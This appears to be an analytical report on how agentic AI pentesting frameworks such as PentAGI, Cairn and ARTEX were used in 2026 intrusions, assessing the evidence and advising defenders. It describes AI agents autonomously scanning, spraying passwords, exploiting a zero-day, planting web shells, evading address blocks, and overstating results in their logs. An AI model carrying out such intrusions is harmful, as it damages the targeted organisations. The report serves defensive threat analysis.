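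WgpSec's *tchkiller*, the project page of a rival entry, describes four areas of the second contest:

- weaknesses in web applications;
- published flaws, cloud services and AI infrastructure;
- networks with several layers, where agents had to move from one machine to another and keep their access;
- Windows domains, the systems that many organisations use to manage accounts and computers.

This is a broader test than the three web applications on which Conde and colleagues measured PentAGI. Cairn solved all 54 problems, and Tencent Cloud confirms that no other team did. The run cost 7,692 yuan (roughly $1,100), or about 142 yuan per problem. Tencent Cloud also links to every team's complete conversation logs, so outsiders can examine how the agents reached their solutions.

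The developers say the full system first ran at 4 a.m. on the day of the contest. They say they had not trained or tuned it for the problems, or given it specialised tools or a library of documents to search. If so, they can't have fitted Cairn closely to the test. WgpSec, by contrast, gave its agents a library of more than 500 known flaws, which they had to consult whenever they identified a product.

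Cairn finished third despite its perfect score. SourcePulse's *Tsec-Hackathon by Yeti-791*, an automated summary of the organiser's page, states that final scores combined online performance with an in-person presentation. That may be only part of the explanation, since ara.so ranks Cairn fourth in the online stage. If that is right, the online score must have depended on more than the number of problems solved, perhaps also on speed.

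The contest doesn't show whether roles help. The winning team used a manager, a solver and an observer, and had seven models compete for the work. In the contest's first edition, a team whose program had 100 lines of code came fourth. A strong model can evidently do well with very different frameworks. To measure what Cairn's board contributes, someone would have to run the same model several times on the same problems, with and without the board.

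A perfect score on 54 problems is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, if new problems resemble the old ones and are independent of each other. Defended networks may not resemble the contest problems at all. Every contest problem had a solution, and a flag confirmed when the agents had found it. A company's network may have no usable weakness, and its defenders can block an address, disable a stolen account or disconnect a machine during the attack. The published result doesn't measure whether Cairn's agents can avoid detection or recover when defenders intervene.

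Even the figures from real attacks give only a rough idea of how often Cairn succeeds. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers using Cairn gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targeted organisations, a success rate of at most 53%. The attackers chose those targets themselves, so the rate for a typical company could be much lower.

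## What Google and Mandiant reported about the intrusions

Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which GTIG and Mandiant published on 30 October, reports that threat actors have used both PentAGI and Cairn against real targets. The title refers to another framework, and Google's summary describes the report as guidance against attackers who use "ARTEX and similar agentic pentesting frameworks", which include PentAGI and Cairn.

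Google and Mandiant open by describing recent intrusions, a stronger claim than reporting scans or attempts. They call the intrusions "highly-automated", which stops short of fully autonomous. They also link the intrusions to a shift GTIG reported in September, when the most advanced attackers were starting to move from typing requests into a chatbot to letting agents carry out a series of steps.

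The late-August date comes from the news outlet RuntimeWire's summary of the report. It seems to apply to the frameworks as a group, so it doesn't establish that attackers were using PentAGI or Cairn by then. It may also reflect when investigators first noticed such use, since PentAGI's code had been public for more than 19 months. ARTEX had been public for only about a month, and the FBI dates its malicious use to at least August, so the late-August date would make sense even if it described ARTEX alone.

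Zorz reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately dated attackers' operations with Cairn to August and September 2026.

News coverage of Google's findings adds little about either tool. *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to 'inflection point,' Google warns* (Geller, 2026) covers a further warning that Google issued on 16 November. Reed (2026), in *Google Threat Intelligence Group Finds Multiple Cyber Attacks Using Pentesting AI*, lists PentAGI and Cairn alongside ARTEX and a fourth framework, CyberStrikeAI, but does not connect PentAGI or Cairn to any victim, threat actor, stage of attack or outcome. Reed also notes that Google and Mandiant had not said how many intrusions the frameworks enabled.

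Mandiant and GTIG investigate real attacks, so even a bare mention of PentAGI and Cairn makes it likely that someone used each tool in one. But without details of what the investigators found, the mention doesn't show how much an attacker relied on the tools. An attacker might have let the agents run a whole break-in, or used them only for a few hours of scanning before breaking in by hand.

### How investigators identify a framework

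An attacker's own server usually provides the best evidence, because frameworks such as PentAGI and Cairn have to record their work to function. For example, Unit 42 cited Cairn's own logs in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) and found that the attackers were running a modified fork with a pack of exploitation skills that the public version lacks.

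Snorre judged that more than 20 of the Cairn panels operators had left exposed were probably malicious. Legitimate red teams run the same software, so an investigator has to judge whether an operation was lawful by its targets and goals.

A log is better evidence of which framework the attackers used than of what they achieved, because much of it is model output describing the model's own results. Models overstate their findings, as Anthropic saw in the 2025 espionage campaign. Confirming what the attackers achieved requires evidence from the victim's systems or the stolen data.

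Investigators can also compare the code in program files to find copies of ARTEX that a search for its name would miss. ReversingLabs examined 184 compiled copies of ARTEX and sorted them into 11 families of forks with the same core, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Some operators had renamed the program AntiFox or ScopeWeaver, and others had given its web pages harmless-looking titles.

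The victim may never have a copy of the framework to examine, because it normally runs on the attacker's computer. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes a campaign that used CyberStrikeAI and was investigated by the security company Kaspersky. The program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received. An investigator could learn from that program alone how the attacker controlled the machine, but probably not what was choosing the commands.

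Amazon executives say that AI hacking tools leave recognisable traces, although the attackers can move quickly and blend in (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*). Dekel and Fakterman (2026, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*) likewise found that attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. For ARTEX, the FBI lists bursts of more than 500 requests in search of hidden web directories, and permission checks that each took less than a second.

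Speed shows only that the attacker automated the work, since an ordinary script can send requests as fast as an agent. A better sign of an agent is a change of method after an error, such as a new script suited to that server within seconds of a failed login. Even that doesn't identify the framework, because ARTEX, PentAGI and Cairn can all use the same models and scanners.

An invented calculation shows how much the kind of evidence matters. Suppose one in ten automated attacks uses ARTEX, and a certain traffic pattern appears in 90% of those attacks and 30% of the others. When investigators see the pattern, the chance that the attacker used ARTEX is only 25%:

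0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

If they instead find a log format that appears in 90% of ARTEX attacks but only 0.1% of others, the chance is about 99%.

*ARTEX and Friends* does not specify in its opening which kind of evidence led the investigators to each framework. The claim about PentAGI and Cairn therefore rests largely on the investigators' reputation. For ARTEX, by contrast, several companies have described particular victims and methods.

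### What ARTEX is

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026, under the same licence as Cairn. Within ten weeks it had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, about a tenth as many as PentAGI had in July. But criminal use of ARTEX is far better documented than criminal use of PentAGI, so popularity on GitHub is a poor guide to which tool attackers will choose. ARTEX is unrelated to ARTEMIS, the research framework that Lin and colleagues tested.

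ARTEX has no model of its own. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and a main agent passes the work to planner agents, which work out the next steps, and worker agents, which carry them out. They record what they learn in a shared graph, so a planner can use a password that a worker found in another part of the network. ARTEX divides work among agents much as PentAGI does, and keeps a shared record like Cairn's.

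ARTEX's documentation cites Cairn as a design reference, which explains the resemblance. The two are separate projects, linked only by their design. None of the ARTEX cases is evidence that anyone used Cairn or PentAGI in an intrusion, or that either would have worked as well.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice of 13 November, lists models that ARTEX can use, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and several Chinese families. The agents, which the FBI calls "super intelligence" agents, are language models with tools. The most common models on attacker-controlled instances were DeepSeek's Flash versions, which the FBI describes as reasonably capable, cheap and lacking visible safeguards.

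Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October, but forks and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO were still circulating. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles. The FBI expects there to be many more installations, since many are behind firewalls. Some operators may be testing their own systems, so neither number is a count of attackers.

YAC News describes a ready-made ARTEX package with a hidden backdoor that could let outsiders control the computer running it. People downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 internet-facing installations were running it between 2 and 4 November. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that examined the case, found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor. If someone did, they might have directed attacks from a server that belonged to someone else, and the server's records could lead investigators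 to the wrong person.

### Vapor Panda's 200 targets

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, published on 29 October 2026, is the most detailed account of an ARTEX campaign. The security company attributes the campaign to Vapor Panda, a China-based espionage group first identified in February 2021. CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI tools before.

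Vapor Panda began using ARTEX on 17 October, nine days after Autumn-27 withdrew it. Over the next 11 days, the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists foreign ministries on several continents, the presidency of a European country and 19 US organisations, in fields including semiconductors, defence and nuclear work.

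CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. They installed BloodAlchemy, a backdoor derived from older malware, then scanned the networks and tried passwords on other machines. At least 12 more organisations faced searches for exposed credentials or password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts.

Nine out of 200 is 4.5%, and the true denominator is somewhat larger. CrowdStrike may also have missed some break-ins, so the share is a lower bound on the group's success. Some coverage does not clearly distinguish targets from victims. *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026) describes telecom companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines as compromised, whereas The Hacker News includes them in CrowdStrike's list of targets.

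CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work, including the operator's instructions in Chinese. The operator set goals and stepped in at decision points, for example to have the agents look for administrators' passwords or find out which machines had security software. Between those points, the agents worked on their own and tried another route when one failed.

At one Greek government body, the operator supplied keys as well as directions. The agents received a set of authentication keys from 2022, which the organisation had apparently never replaced, and used them to read mailboxes. In one user's sent mail they found settings for remote access to the internal network. To connect, they also needed a key that the operator provided and described as coming from a 2024 leak. The intrusion thus depended heavily on keys that Vapor Panda already held, which the agents combined with the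 settings they had found.

In one intrusion, the planner agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. That total includes a lot of repeated text, because a model rereads its instructions and notes at almost every turn. A planner that reread 50,000 tokens each time would reach 1.4 billion after 28,000 turns. The figure is a better measure of automated activity than of the job's difficulty, and an inefficient agent can use more tokens than a good one.

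CrowdStrike concludes that ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could have handled by hand, while the group's basic mission stayed the same. The 11-day campaign fits that conclusion well, but a comparison with the team's earlier work would be stronger evidence, since a group can also pursue more targets by putting less effort into each.

### ConnectWise and the three-hour figure

ConnectWise makes software for managing other organisations' computer systems and runs a cloud backup service. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the compromise of that service to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese government. A supply chain compromise is an attack on a supplier that gives the attacker a route to its customers.

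The attackers obtained application identities, which are accounts that belong to software instead of people. ConnectWise's backup software used these identities to sign in to its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) reports that Storm-0940 tried to use them to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, which are individual organisations' separate areas in Microsoft's cloud.

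*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft's figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. At that rate, one attempt on each of 2,250 tenants would take about 47 seconds. A defender alerted after the first attempt would have had almost no time to warn the other tenants.

The FBI later wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. That goes further than Microsoft's finding of attempted sign-ins, which can fail. YAC News, which traced the FBI's figures to their sources, also describes them as attempts. The attackers could have entered far fewer tenants.

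The compromise was part of a wider campaign against hundreds of organisations that began by September. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft found that most of the targeting failed, but that Storm-0940 gained lasting privileged access at many organisations, meaning control of an account with far-reaching rights, such as an administrator's.

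The FBI's figure of under three hours to privileged access also comes from Microsoft. In several cases, the attackers gained that access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. This is a warning to defenders, many of whom take longer than that to investigate an alert. But the figure describes the fastest successes rather than an average, and it excludes attempts that failed.

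The CyberStrikeAI intrusion that Kaspersky reported was much slower. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. Once installed, the agent secured its access and surveyed the machine in two minutes, and mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later it spread to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database, all in under an hour. The attackers controlled the main administrator accounts three to four days after installing the agent.

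The two cases are not directly comparable because one involves cloud accounts and the other an internal network. But they show that an attack with fast individual steps can still take days if there are long pauses between steps. It matters to defenders whether the operator or the agent caused those pauses, because an agent does not have to wait for a person to return.

### The South Korean thefts and the FBI notice

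The third large ARTEX case is a series of thefts from South Korean financial institutions, in which attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. The FBI describes the attackers as financially motivated and credits CrowdStrike, the security company Zscaler and CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions. In its summary, the FBI does not say how many institutions were affected or how much of the work the agents did.

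The FBI adds that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" have used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in ten sectors, including energy, healthcare and law. Most of the detail in the FBI's notice comes from companies that had already published it, so the notice adds little independent confirmation. For example, the three-hour figure that both the FBI and Microsoft give comes from a single measurement.

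In the FBI's list of observed activity, the agents did much of what a skilled intruder would do. They catalogued more than 110,000 entries in one network's directory of users and machines, and in another case changed a system that distributes iPhone apps. But security software blocked several of their attempts to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts across a Windows network.

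The FBI also warns that people with little technical skill can use ARTEX to run complex attacks on many targets. This is plausible because the operator can state a goal in plain language, but the two campaigns with a named attacker don't demonstrate it. Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 have both been active since 2021, and Vapor Panda's operator knew which stolen keys to give the agents and when to intervene. These cases are better evidence that ARTEX helps experienced groups work faster and attack more targets at once.

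The agents' noise helps defenders somewhat. According to the FBI, ARTEX generates heavy traffic that may trigger alerts, but the attack can be over before anyone coordinates a response. A quieter attacker working by hand might stay hidden longer but would give defenders more time to act on the alerts they received.

### What is documented for each tool

- For PentAGI, there is Google and Mandiant's inclusion of it among the frameworks that threat actors used in intrusions. Still missing are a dated case, a victim, a threat actor, an outcome and the traces that led the investigators to PentAGI.
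- For Cairn, there is the same mention, and Unit 42 separately documented attacks on at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. It is unclear whether Google and Mandiant meant these attacks or others, and how closely the results in Cairn's logs match what the victims lost.
- For ARTEX, there are a release date, a known design, two campaigns with named attackers, nine organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in, and thefts of data on about 67,000 South Koreans. Still missing are the overall success rate, the typical time to privileged access, the number of ConnectWise customers' tenants that the attackers entered, and a comparison with similar attackers working without ARTEX.

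## Other evidence from November and December 2026

The reports that followed *ARTEX and Friends* added much independent evidence about Cairn but very little about PentAGI. On 13 November, Cisco Talos, working separately from Google, reported finding more than 700 running copies of PentAGI that anyone on the internet could reach. That count doesn't show how many people use PentAGI in attacks.

### What a count of instances measures

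Talos took the figure from Censys, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. Censys contacts addresses all over the internet and stores their responses, including the title of any web page they return, which a browser shows on its tab. Talos counted the records of pages titled "PentAGI".

A match means that a page with that title was online when Censys last checked, but it doesn't identify who put it there. The 700 matches probably include servers run by professional testers, students, researchers comparing tools, and people who tried PentAGI briefly and left it running. Some may be decoys that researchers set up to attract and study intruders. One person may also run several of the servers.

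The search also misses some copies. PentAGI's web interface is closed to other machines by default, so an installation with default settings never appears in Censys. Operators can also put PentAGI behind a firewall or change the page title, and attackers have more reason to do so than most operators.

These errors have opposite effects, and nobody has measured either. If attackers own 1% of the 700 copies and expose half of the copies they run, they would have 14 in all (7 / 0.5). If they own 5% and expose only one copy in ten, they would have 350 (35 / 0.1). The count fits both guesses equally well. In its description of PentAGI, Talos covers the interface and the number of instances but names no attacker or victim.

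Snorre published the closest equivalent count for Cairn on 19 October. Snorre also started from internet-wide searches, but could then view the projects on Cairn panels that had no password. After excluding panels that were empty, protected, for demonstration or apparently lawful, Snorre judged more than 20 to be probably malicious. Talos didn't sort its 700 this way, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which tool attackers prefer.

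Fourteen of the malicious panels, up to two-thirds of the total, probably belonged to one Chinese-language group, so there were probably fewer attackers than panels. The group had more than 1,100 attack projects and mostly wanted lasting access to the payment systems of online shops in the United States, Japan and Australia. Snorre saw only financial motives on the panels, but suspected that state-sponsored groups would know how to secure theirs.

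A day later, Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reported that at least three threat actors were using Cairn. The article's summary also describes "hundreds of organizations" as hit, but that count may include failed attempts. The article appeared so soon after Snorre's report that the two may be based on the same panels.

### Two closer looks at Cairn

On 12 November, Unit 42 published its investigation of the Cairn campaign against at least 19 organisations. Zorz reports that seven of the targets were in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 had moderate confidence that the aim was to collect intelligence for China-linked interests, and believed that one operator or a small team ran all 25 operations.

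The operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. At an industry standards body, the attackers obtained dozens of working credentials and overwrote a document used in a live ballot. At a semiconductor company, they created new administrator accounts. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) reports that these accounts were in a production system. At a US teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records, and its log is the only source for that number.

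The operator often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. But one task against a semiconductor equipment supplier included the addresses of its remote-access gateways and shared passwords for several sites, which somebody must have gathered beforehand. The operator also seems to have compared models, trying a stronger version of DeepSeek on targets that had withstood a cheaper one. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), the researchers couldn't link every operation to a specific target, so 19 is a minimum.

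Most of the weaknesses were familiar ones, such as default passwords and old published flaws. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks and the range of targets without making the attacks more complex.

Amazon's case, published on 20 November, is a partial exception. Amazon's analysts found an open Cairn instance on 10 September and read the operator's instructions and the agents' output (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*). The activity had begun on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026). The operator gave the agents addresses at universities in East Asia, outside mainland China, and told them to get "shell access", the ability to run commands on a machine.

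Most of what the agents tried didn't work. One operation ran for 16 hours and took 148 actions, about one every six and a half minutes, before failing. Another failed after the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, which an ordinary script could also have done.

The agents got in through MONAI Label, an open-source program for annotating medical images. A flaw in the program let outsiders write files where they shouldn't have been able to, and Amazon was highly confident that it was a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's developers. Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026) reports that the agents went from mapping the program's interface to writing files in about 11 minutes. They later gained full control of the server. No update existed to fix the flaw, but keeping the program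 off the public internet might have protected the university.

The 11-minute figure excludes the many hours of failed operations against other systems, so it is a poor guide to how long Cairn usually needs. The second victim is also less certain than the first. The operator directed the agents into another university's network, and Amazon inferred that the attacker had used the same flaw there.

This is still the best public evidence of what Cairn can do for an attacker, because the central finding doesn't depend on the agents' own account. MONAI Label's developers published an advisory rating the flaw critical. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 24 November the flaw was also on a list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The advisory and the listing confirm the flaw, but not what the universities lost.

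Amazon attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a China-linked actor, but doesn't establish that the actor worked for a state. If it did, Snorre was too generous in expecting state groups to secure their panels.

Amazon also cited a September study by Gambit Security, which documented criminals using Cairn to break into online retailers. Gambit, Snorre, Unit 42 and Amazon each had evidence of malicious Cairn use that didn't come from Google, but they may not have found four different sets of attackers. Snorre began searching because of Gambit's study and also found a group attacking online shops, who could be the same criminals.

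### Google's update of 16 November

The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* names PentAGI and Cairn again. According to Reed, it lists them with ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as frameworks attackers had already turned to in the previous quarter. The list repeats what Google and Mandiant published in October, so it does not confirm it further.

*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) adds that Google saw Cairn in intrusion activity against organisations including some in the US aerospace sector. Google also saw a tool based on PentAGI scanning organisations across Asia for weaknesses.

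Google's October report included PentAGI among frameworks used in intrusions, but the more specific account in November describes its use only for reconnaissance. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) mentions PentAGI and Cairn in one sentence about activity against a US aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia, so a reader could easily conclude that attackers had used PentAGI to break in.

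An attacker who built a new tool "based on" PentAGI may also have replaced much of its code. The published evidence of PentAGI's misuse is therefore limited to Google's general statement in October and this scanning in November, both reported by the same investigators.

The update's findings on Cairn are consistent with what others had found. The aerospace target could be one of the three defence-related organisations in Unit 42's investigation. Neither company has named its victims, so outsiders can't tell whether these are separate cases.

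### exploit_agent and the claim of a first

The same update describes a system that GTIG calls exploit_agent, which is separate from both PentAGI and Cairn. Investigators found it on an exposed server. It monitors widely used software for security patches. When developers release a patch, the system's agents compare the old and new code to work out which weakness it fixes, then write an attack on that weakness and launch it at machines that don't have the patch.

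This approach relies on the delay between the release of a fix and its installation, so the attacker doesn't need an unknown flaw. Automation helps because the attacker has to act before the fix is installed.

The server also held data stolen from victims, much of it pointing to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Other scripts explored networks, guessed passwords and installed web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder run commands through a web server. One script deleted web shells that rival attackers had left behind.

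Google attributed the system to Russian speakers because of comments in its code, but did not name a group or country. One configuration file included instructions on where to enter the keys for AI services, so the person who wrote exploit_agent may have intended others to run it.

Otto reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. In the sentence he quotes, Google claims only that attackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop for the first time." Finding a weakness and using it are two steps of an intrusion. Someone still has to choose a target, and an intruder usually has to move through the network and find something worth taking.

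Several earlier cases clearly fall short of the claim. People approved the move to exploitation in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025. In the credential theft that Mandiant traced in the second quarter of 2026, a person broke in first and wrote the playbooks. OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* describes an attacker who controlled an agent through Telegram. The agent searched for targets and weaknesses by itself, but the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation.

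Other cases are harder to dismiss. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2 September 2026) describes an attacker whose agents breached a company's network within hours. OffSeq's summary, of the same title, puts the time at under ten hours. It lists the first break-in, network mapping, credential theft and the takeover of the victim's own AI services among the agents' tasks. These tasks cover more of an intrusion than discovery and exploitation do, although "AI-assisted" suggests that a person was involved at some point.

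Amazon's Cairn case is the closest match. In September, Cairn's agents found and exploited an unknown flaw without the operator choosing each step, though the operator did choose the universities and set the goal. If such an operator still counts as outside the loop, then the Cairn case rivals Google's claim and happened two months before Google's report. Finding an unknown flaw is also arguably harder than working backwards from a published fix.

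exploit_agent also fits a stricter definition poorly, because a person built it, supplied its keys and apparently took a particular interest in French websites. Its distinguishing feature is that a software update can start an attack, so no operator has to type in a new goal each time. That is a real advance in automation, which is a more accurate description of the case than "first". Three days earlier, Talos had already written that it had seen frameworks automate the whole attack chain, citing Hephaestus as its example.

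It is also unclear how well exploit_agent works. Google didn't disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had broken into, and the stolen data could have come from the other tools on the server. An automatically written attack may fail. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

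### Unit 42's study of more than ten campaigns

On 24 November, Dekel and Fakterman published Unit 42's broader study of agents in real intrusions. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026 against targets in government, logistics, hospitality, manufacturing, agriculture and education. Faisal names neither PentAGI nor Cairn, so the study is useful here for its description of how attackers and agents share the work.

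In every campaign, human attackers first placed a web shell on a vulnerable web application and then handed control to an agent. They also set the objective and made the larger decisions, such as whether to go after a payment system. The agents explored networks, collected credentials, gained higher privileges and moved to other machines, then reported back.

The agents relied on familiar open-source tools and known weaknesses, including CopyFail and PwnKit, which they used to gain more control over Linux machines. One agent tried five ways in turn to raise its privileges, and wrote its own version of an exploit when the ready-made one failed. Another used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server, then placed web shells in more than 40 locations over about half an hour. Having so many web shells may have made the intruder harder to remove, but it also gave defenders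 more chances to notice the intrusion.

Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over, about 17 times faster. A gap that short probably means the agents often sent commands in batches, because a model needs time to read each result and decide what to do next.

Over longer periods the pace was much lower. In one intrusion, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 active minutes, or one every 10.5 seconds. Another campaign had just over 8,000 commands in 12 days, an average of roughly one every two minutes. The agents worked in fast bursts with long pauses between them. Amazon's Cairn operation was slower still, with 148 actions in 16 hours, but a Cairn action can contain many commands, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

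In all the campaigns, the agents labelled groups of commands with section headings and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half, they also left notes in their scripts on what they were doing and why. Human intruders rarely explain each step in writing, so these notes are a better sign of an agent than speed alone.

The notes don't show which framework was used, because the language model tends to produce these headings and comments whatever program runs it. The agents also generated new code for each target, which made it harder to connect an intrusion to a known group.

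## How defenders, developers and model providers have responded

Defenders have received a lot of advice since October, but little of it is specific to AI. Google and Mandiant wrote *ARTEX and Friends* partly as a guide for organisations facing such attacks, and the FBI and Cisco Talos published warnings on 13 November. CISA's 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), refers readers to the Google and FBI reports and adds a list of measures.

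The advice mainly aims to expose fewer systems, make stolen credentials harder to reuse, detect fast and noisy activity, and contain intrusions before they spread. CISA reasons that agentic frameworks let attackers work faster and reach more targets, but the techniques and weaknesses stay the same. Unit 42 drew a similar conclusion from the Cairn campaign it investigated. According to Zorz, Unit 42 believes that patching, careful account management and exposing fewer systems still work.

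CISA also wrote that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving agentic frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It named PentAGI and Cairn as examples of these frameworks. Italian and Swiss agencies had named both about a week earlier, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). CISA's wording could mean that its staff saw PentAGI in an attack, or only that PentAGI is this kind of framework. CISA described no specific case, so its statement adds a little to the evidence about PentAGI but doesn't establish what attackers did with it.

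### Fewer ways in

CISA's first recommendation is to take systems off the internet where possible. It also advises organisations to update the rest promptly, starting with the most dangerous flaws, and to divide their networks so that an intruder on one machine can't reach all the others.

Defenders need to pay the most attention to neglected systems. The FBI warns that ARTEX is good at finding weaknesses in supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, old services and other systems that get less care than a company's main products. Attacks using Cairn also reached some systems of this kind. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Cairn to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacker had reached a standalone site with only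 product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier.

*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an explanation for this from Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems: skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents make it practical to study a minor company's old web addresses and forgotten programs too.

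The Reuters figures support Roth's argument. The hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 sites using roughly $5,000 of model time, or about $4 per site and $50 per successful break-in. At that price, an attacker needs little reason to target any particular small company.

Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means removing everything that people don't need for their work. Somebody has to find out who still uses an old portal, for example, and some useful features will be lost. But this approach can help even against an unknown flaw, such as the one in Amazon's Cairn case.

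CISA recommends protecting credentials with phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a physical key that works only with the genuine website. The attackers using Cairn guessed dozens of working passwords at the standards body, and this kind of authentication would make such attacks much harder.

Requiring a physical key at login does little to protect accounts used by software, because a program can't press the key's button. The attackers who compromised ConnectWise used such accounts, and Vapor Panda entered a Greek government body with digital keys that were four years old. CISA therefore advises giving each software account access only to what it needs, so that anyone who steals one gains less. Replacing old digital keys would also have helped in the Greek case.

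### Noise and speed

Zorz says attackers who use agentic frameworks trade stealth for speed. This helps defenders detect intrusions but gives them less time to respond. To illustrate the effect on detection with invented numbers, suppose each action by an intruder has a 0.5% chance of setting off an alert, independently of the others. A person who needs only 20 well-chosen actions has about a 10% chance of setting off at least one alert (1 − 0.995^20), while an agent that takes 800 actions has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.995^800).

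On average, the agent's first alert would come after 200 actions (1 / 0.005). One agent that Unit 42 studied ran a command about every 10.5 seconds, and at that pace 200 actions would take 35 minutes. Roth points out that deciding to take a production system offline can then take an hour. By then the agent would have completed about 540 of its 800 actions and might already have copied the data.

Real alerts aren't independent, since a thousand failed logins may set off the same rule a thousand times, and a busy team may have learned to ignore that rule. CISA therefore suggests watching for signs such as bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. It also recommends sending logs to a separate, protected system, where an intruder can't easily alter them.

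Lists of known malicious addresses are less useful. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) cites a ReversingLabs finding that ARTEX's agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes. Talos has seen agentic frameworks route traffic through ordinary home connections, using residential proxies, so blocking an address may also block a customer.

Defenders can still search old logs for the published addresses. Behaviour is a better guide to current attacks because it changes less from one fork to the next. For example, an application that suddenly adds new credentials to itself is suspicious regardless of which program caused it.

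### Containment and its mistakes

Talos warns that agentic frameworks can move too fast for people to identify an attack, assess it and react. CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who may act and which containment steps they may take, and to test those steps. In the example above, removing the hour of discussion would let defenders stop the agent after about 200 actions instead of 540.

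Automatic containment goes further, because software can disconnect a machine or disable an account without human approval, but it also acts on false alarms. Suppose containment costs an organisation D in lost work and, if the intrusion is real, prevents a loss of L. Acting at once reduces losses on average if the probability that the alert is real exceeds D / L.

If disconnecting a laptop costs $500 and could prevent a $100,000 loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is above 0.5%, so software should act on even a weak alert. If stopping a company's ordering system costs $200,000 and could prevent a $1 million loss, the threshold rises to 20%, and many alerts aren't that reliable. A hospital or power company may face dangers that don't fit this calculation.

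Attackers can also exploit a crude automatic rule. If ten wrong passwords lock an account, anyone who knows an employee's username can lock that employee out. Automatic action is therefore safest where it causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as ending one login session or isolating one laptop. Isolating a machine also preserves the contents of its memory, which a shutdown would erase. CISA tells response teams to practise preserving such evidence.

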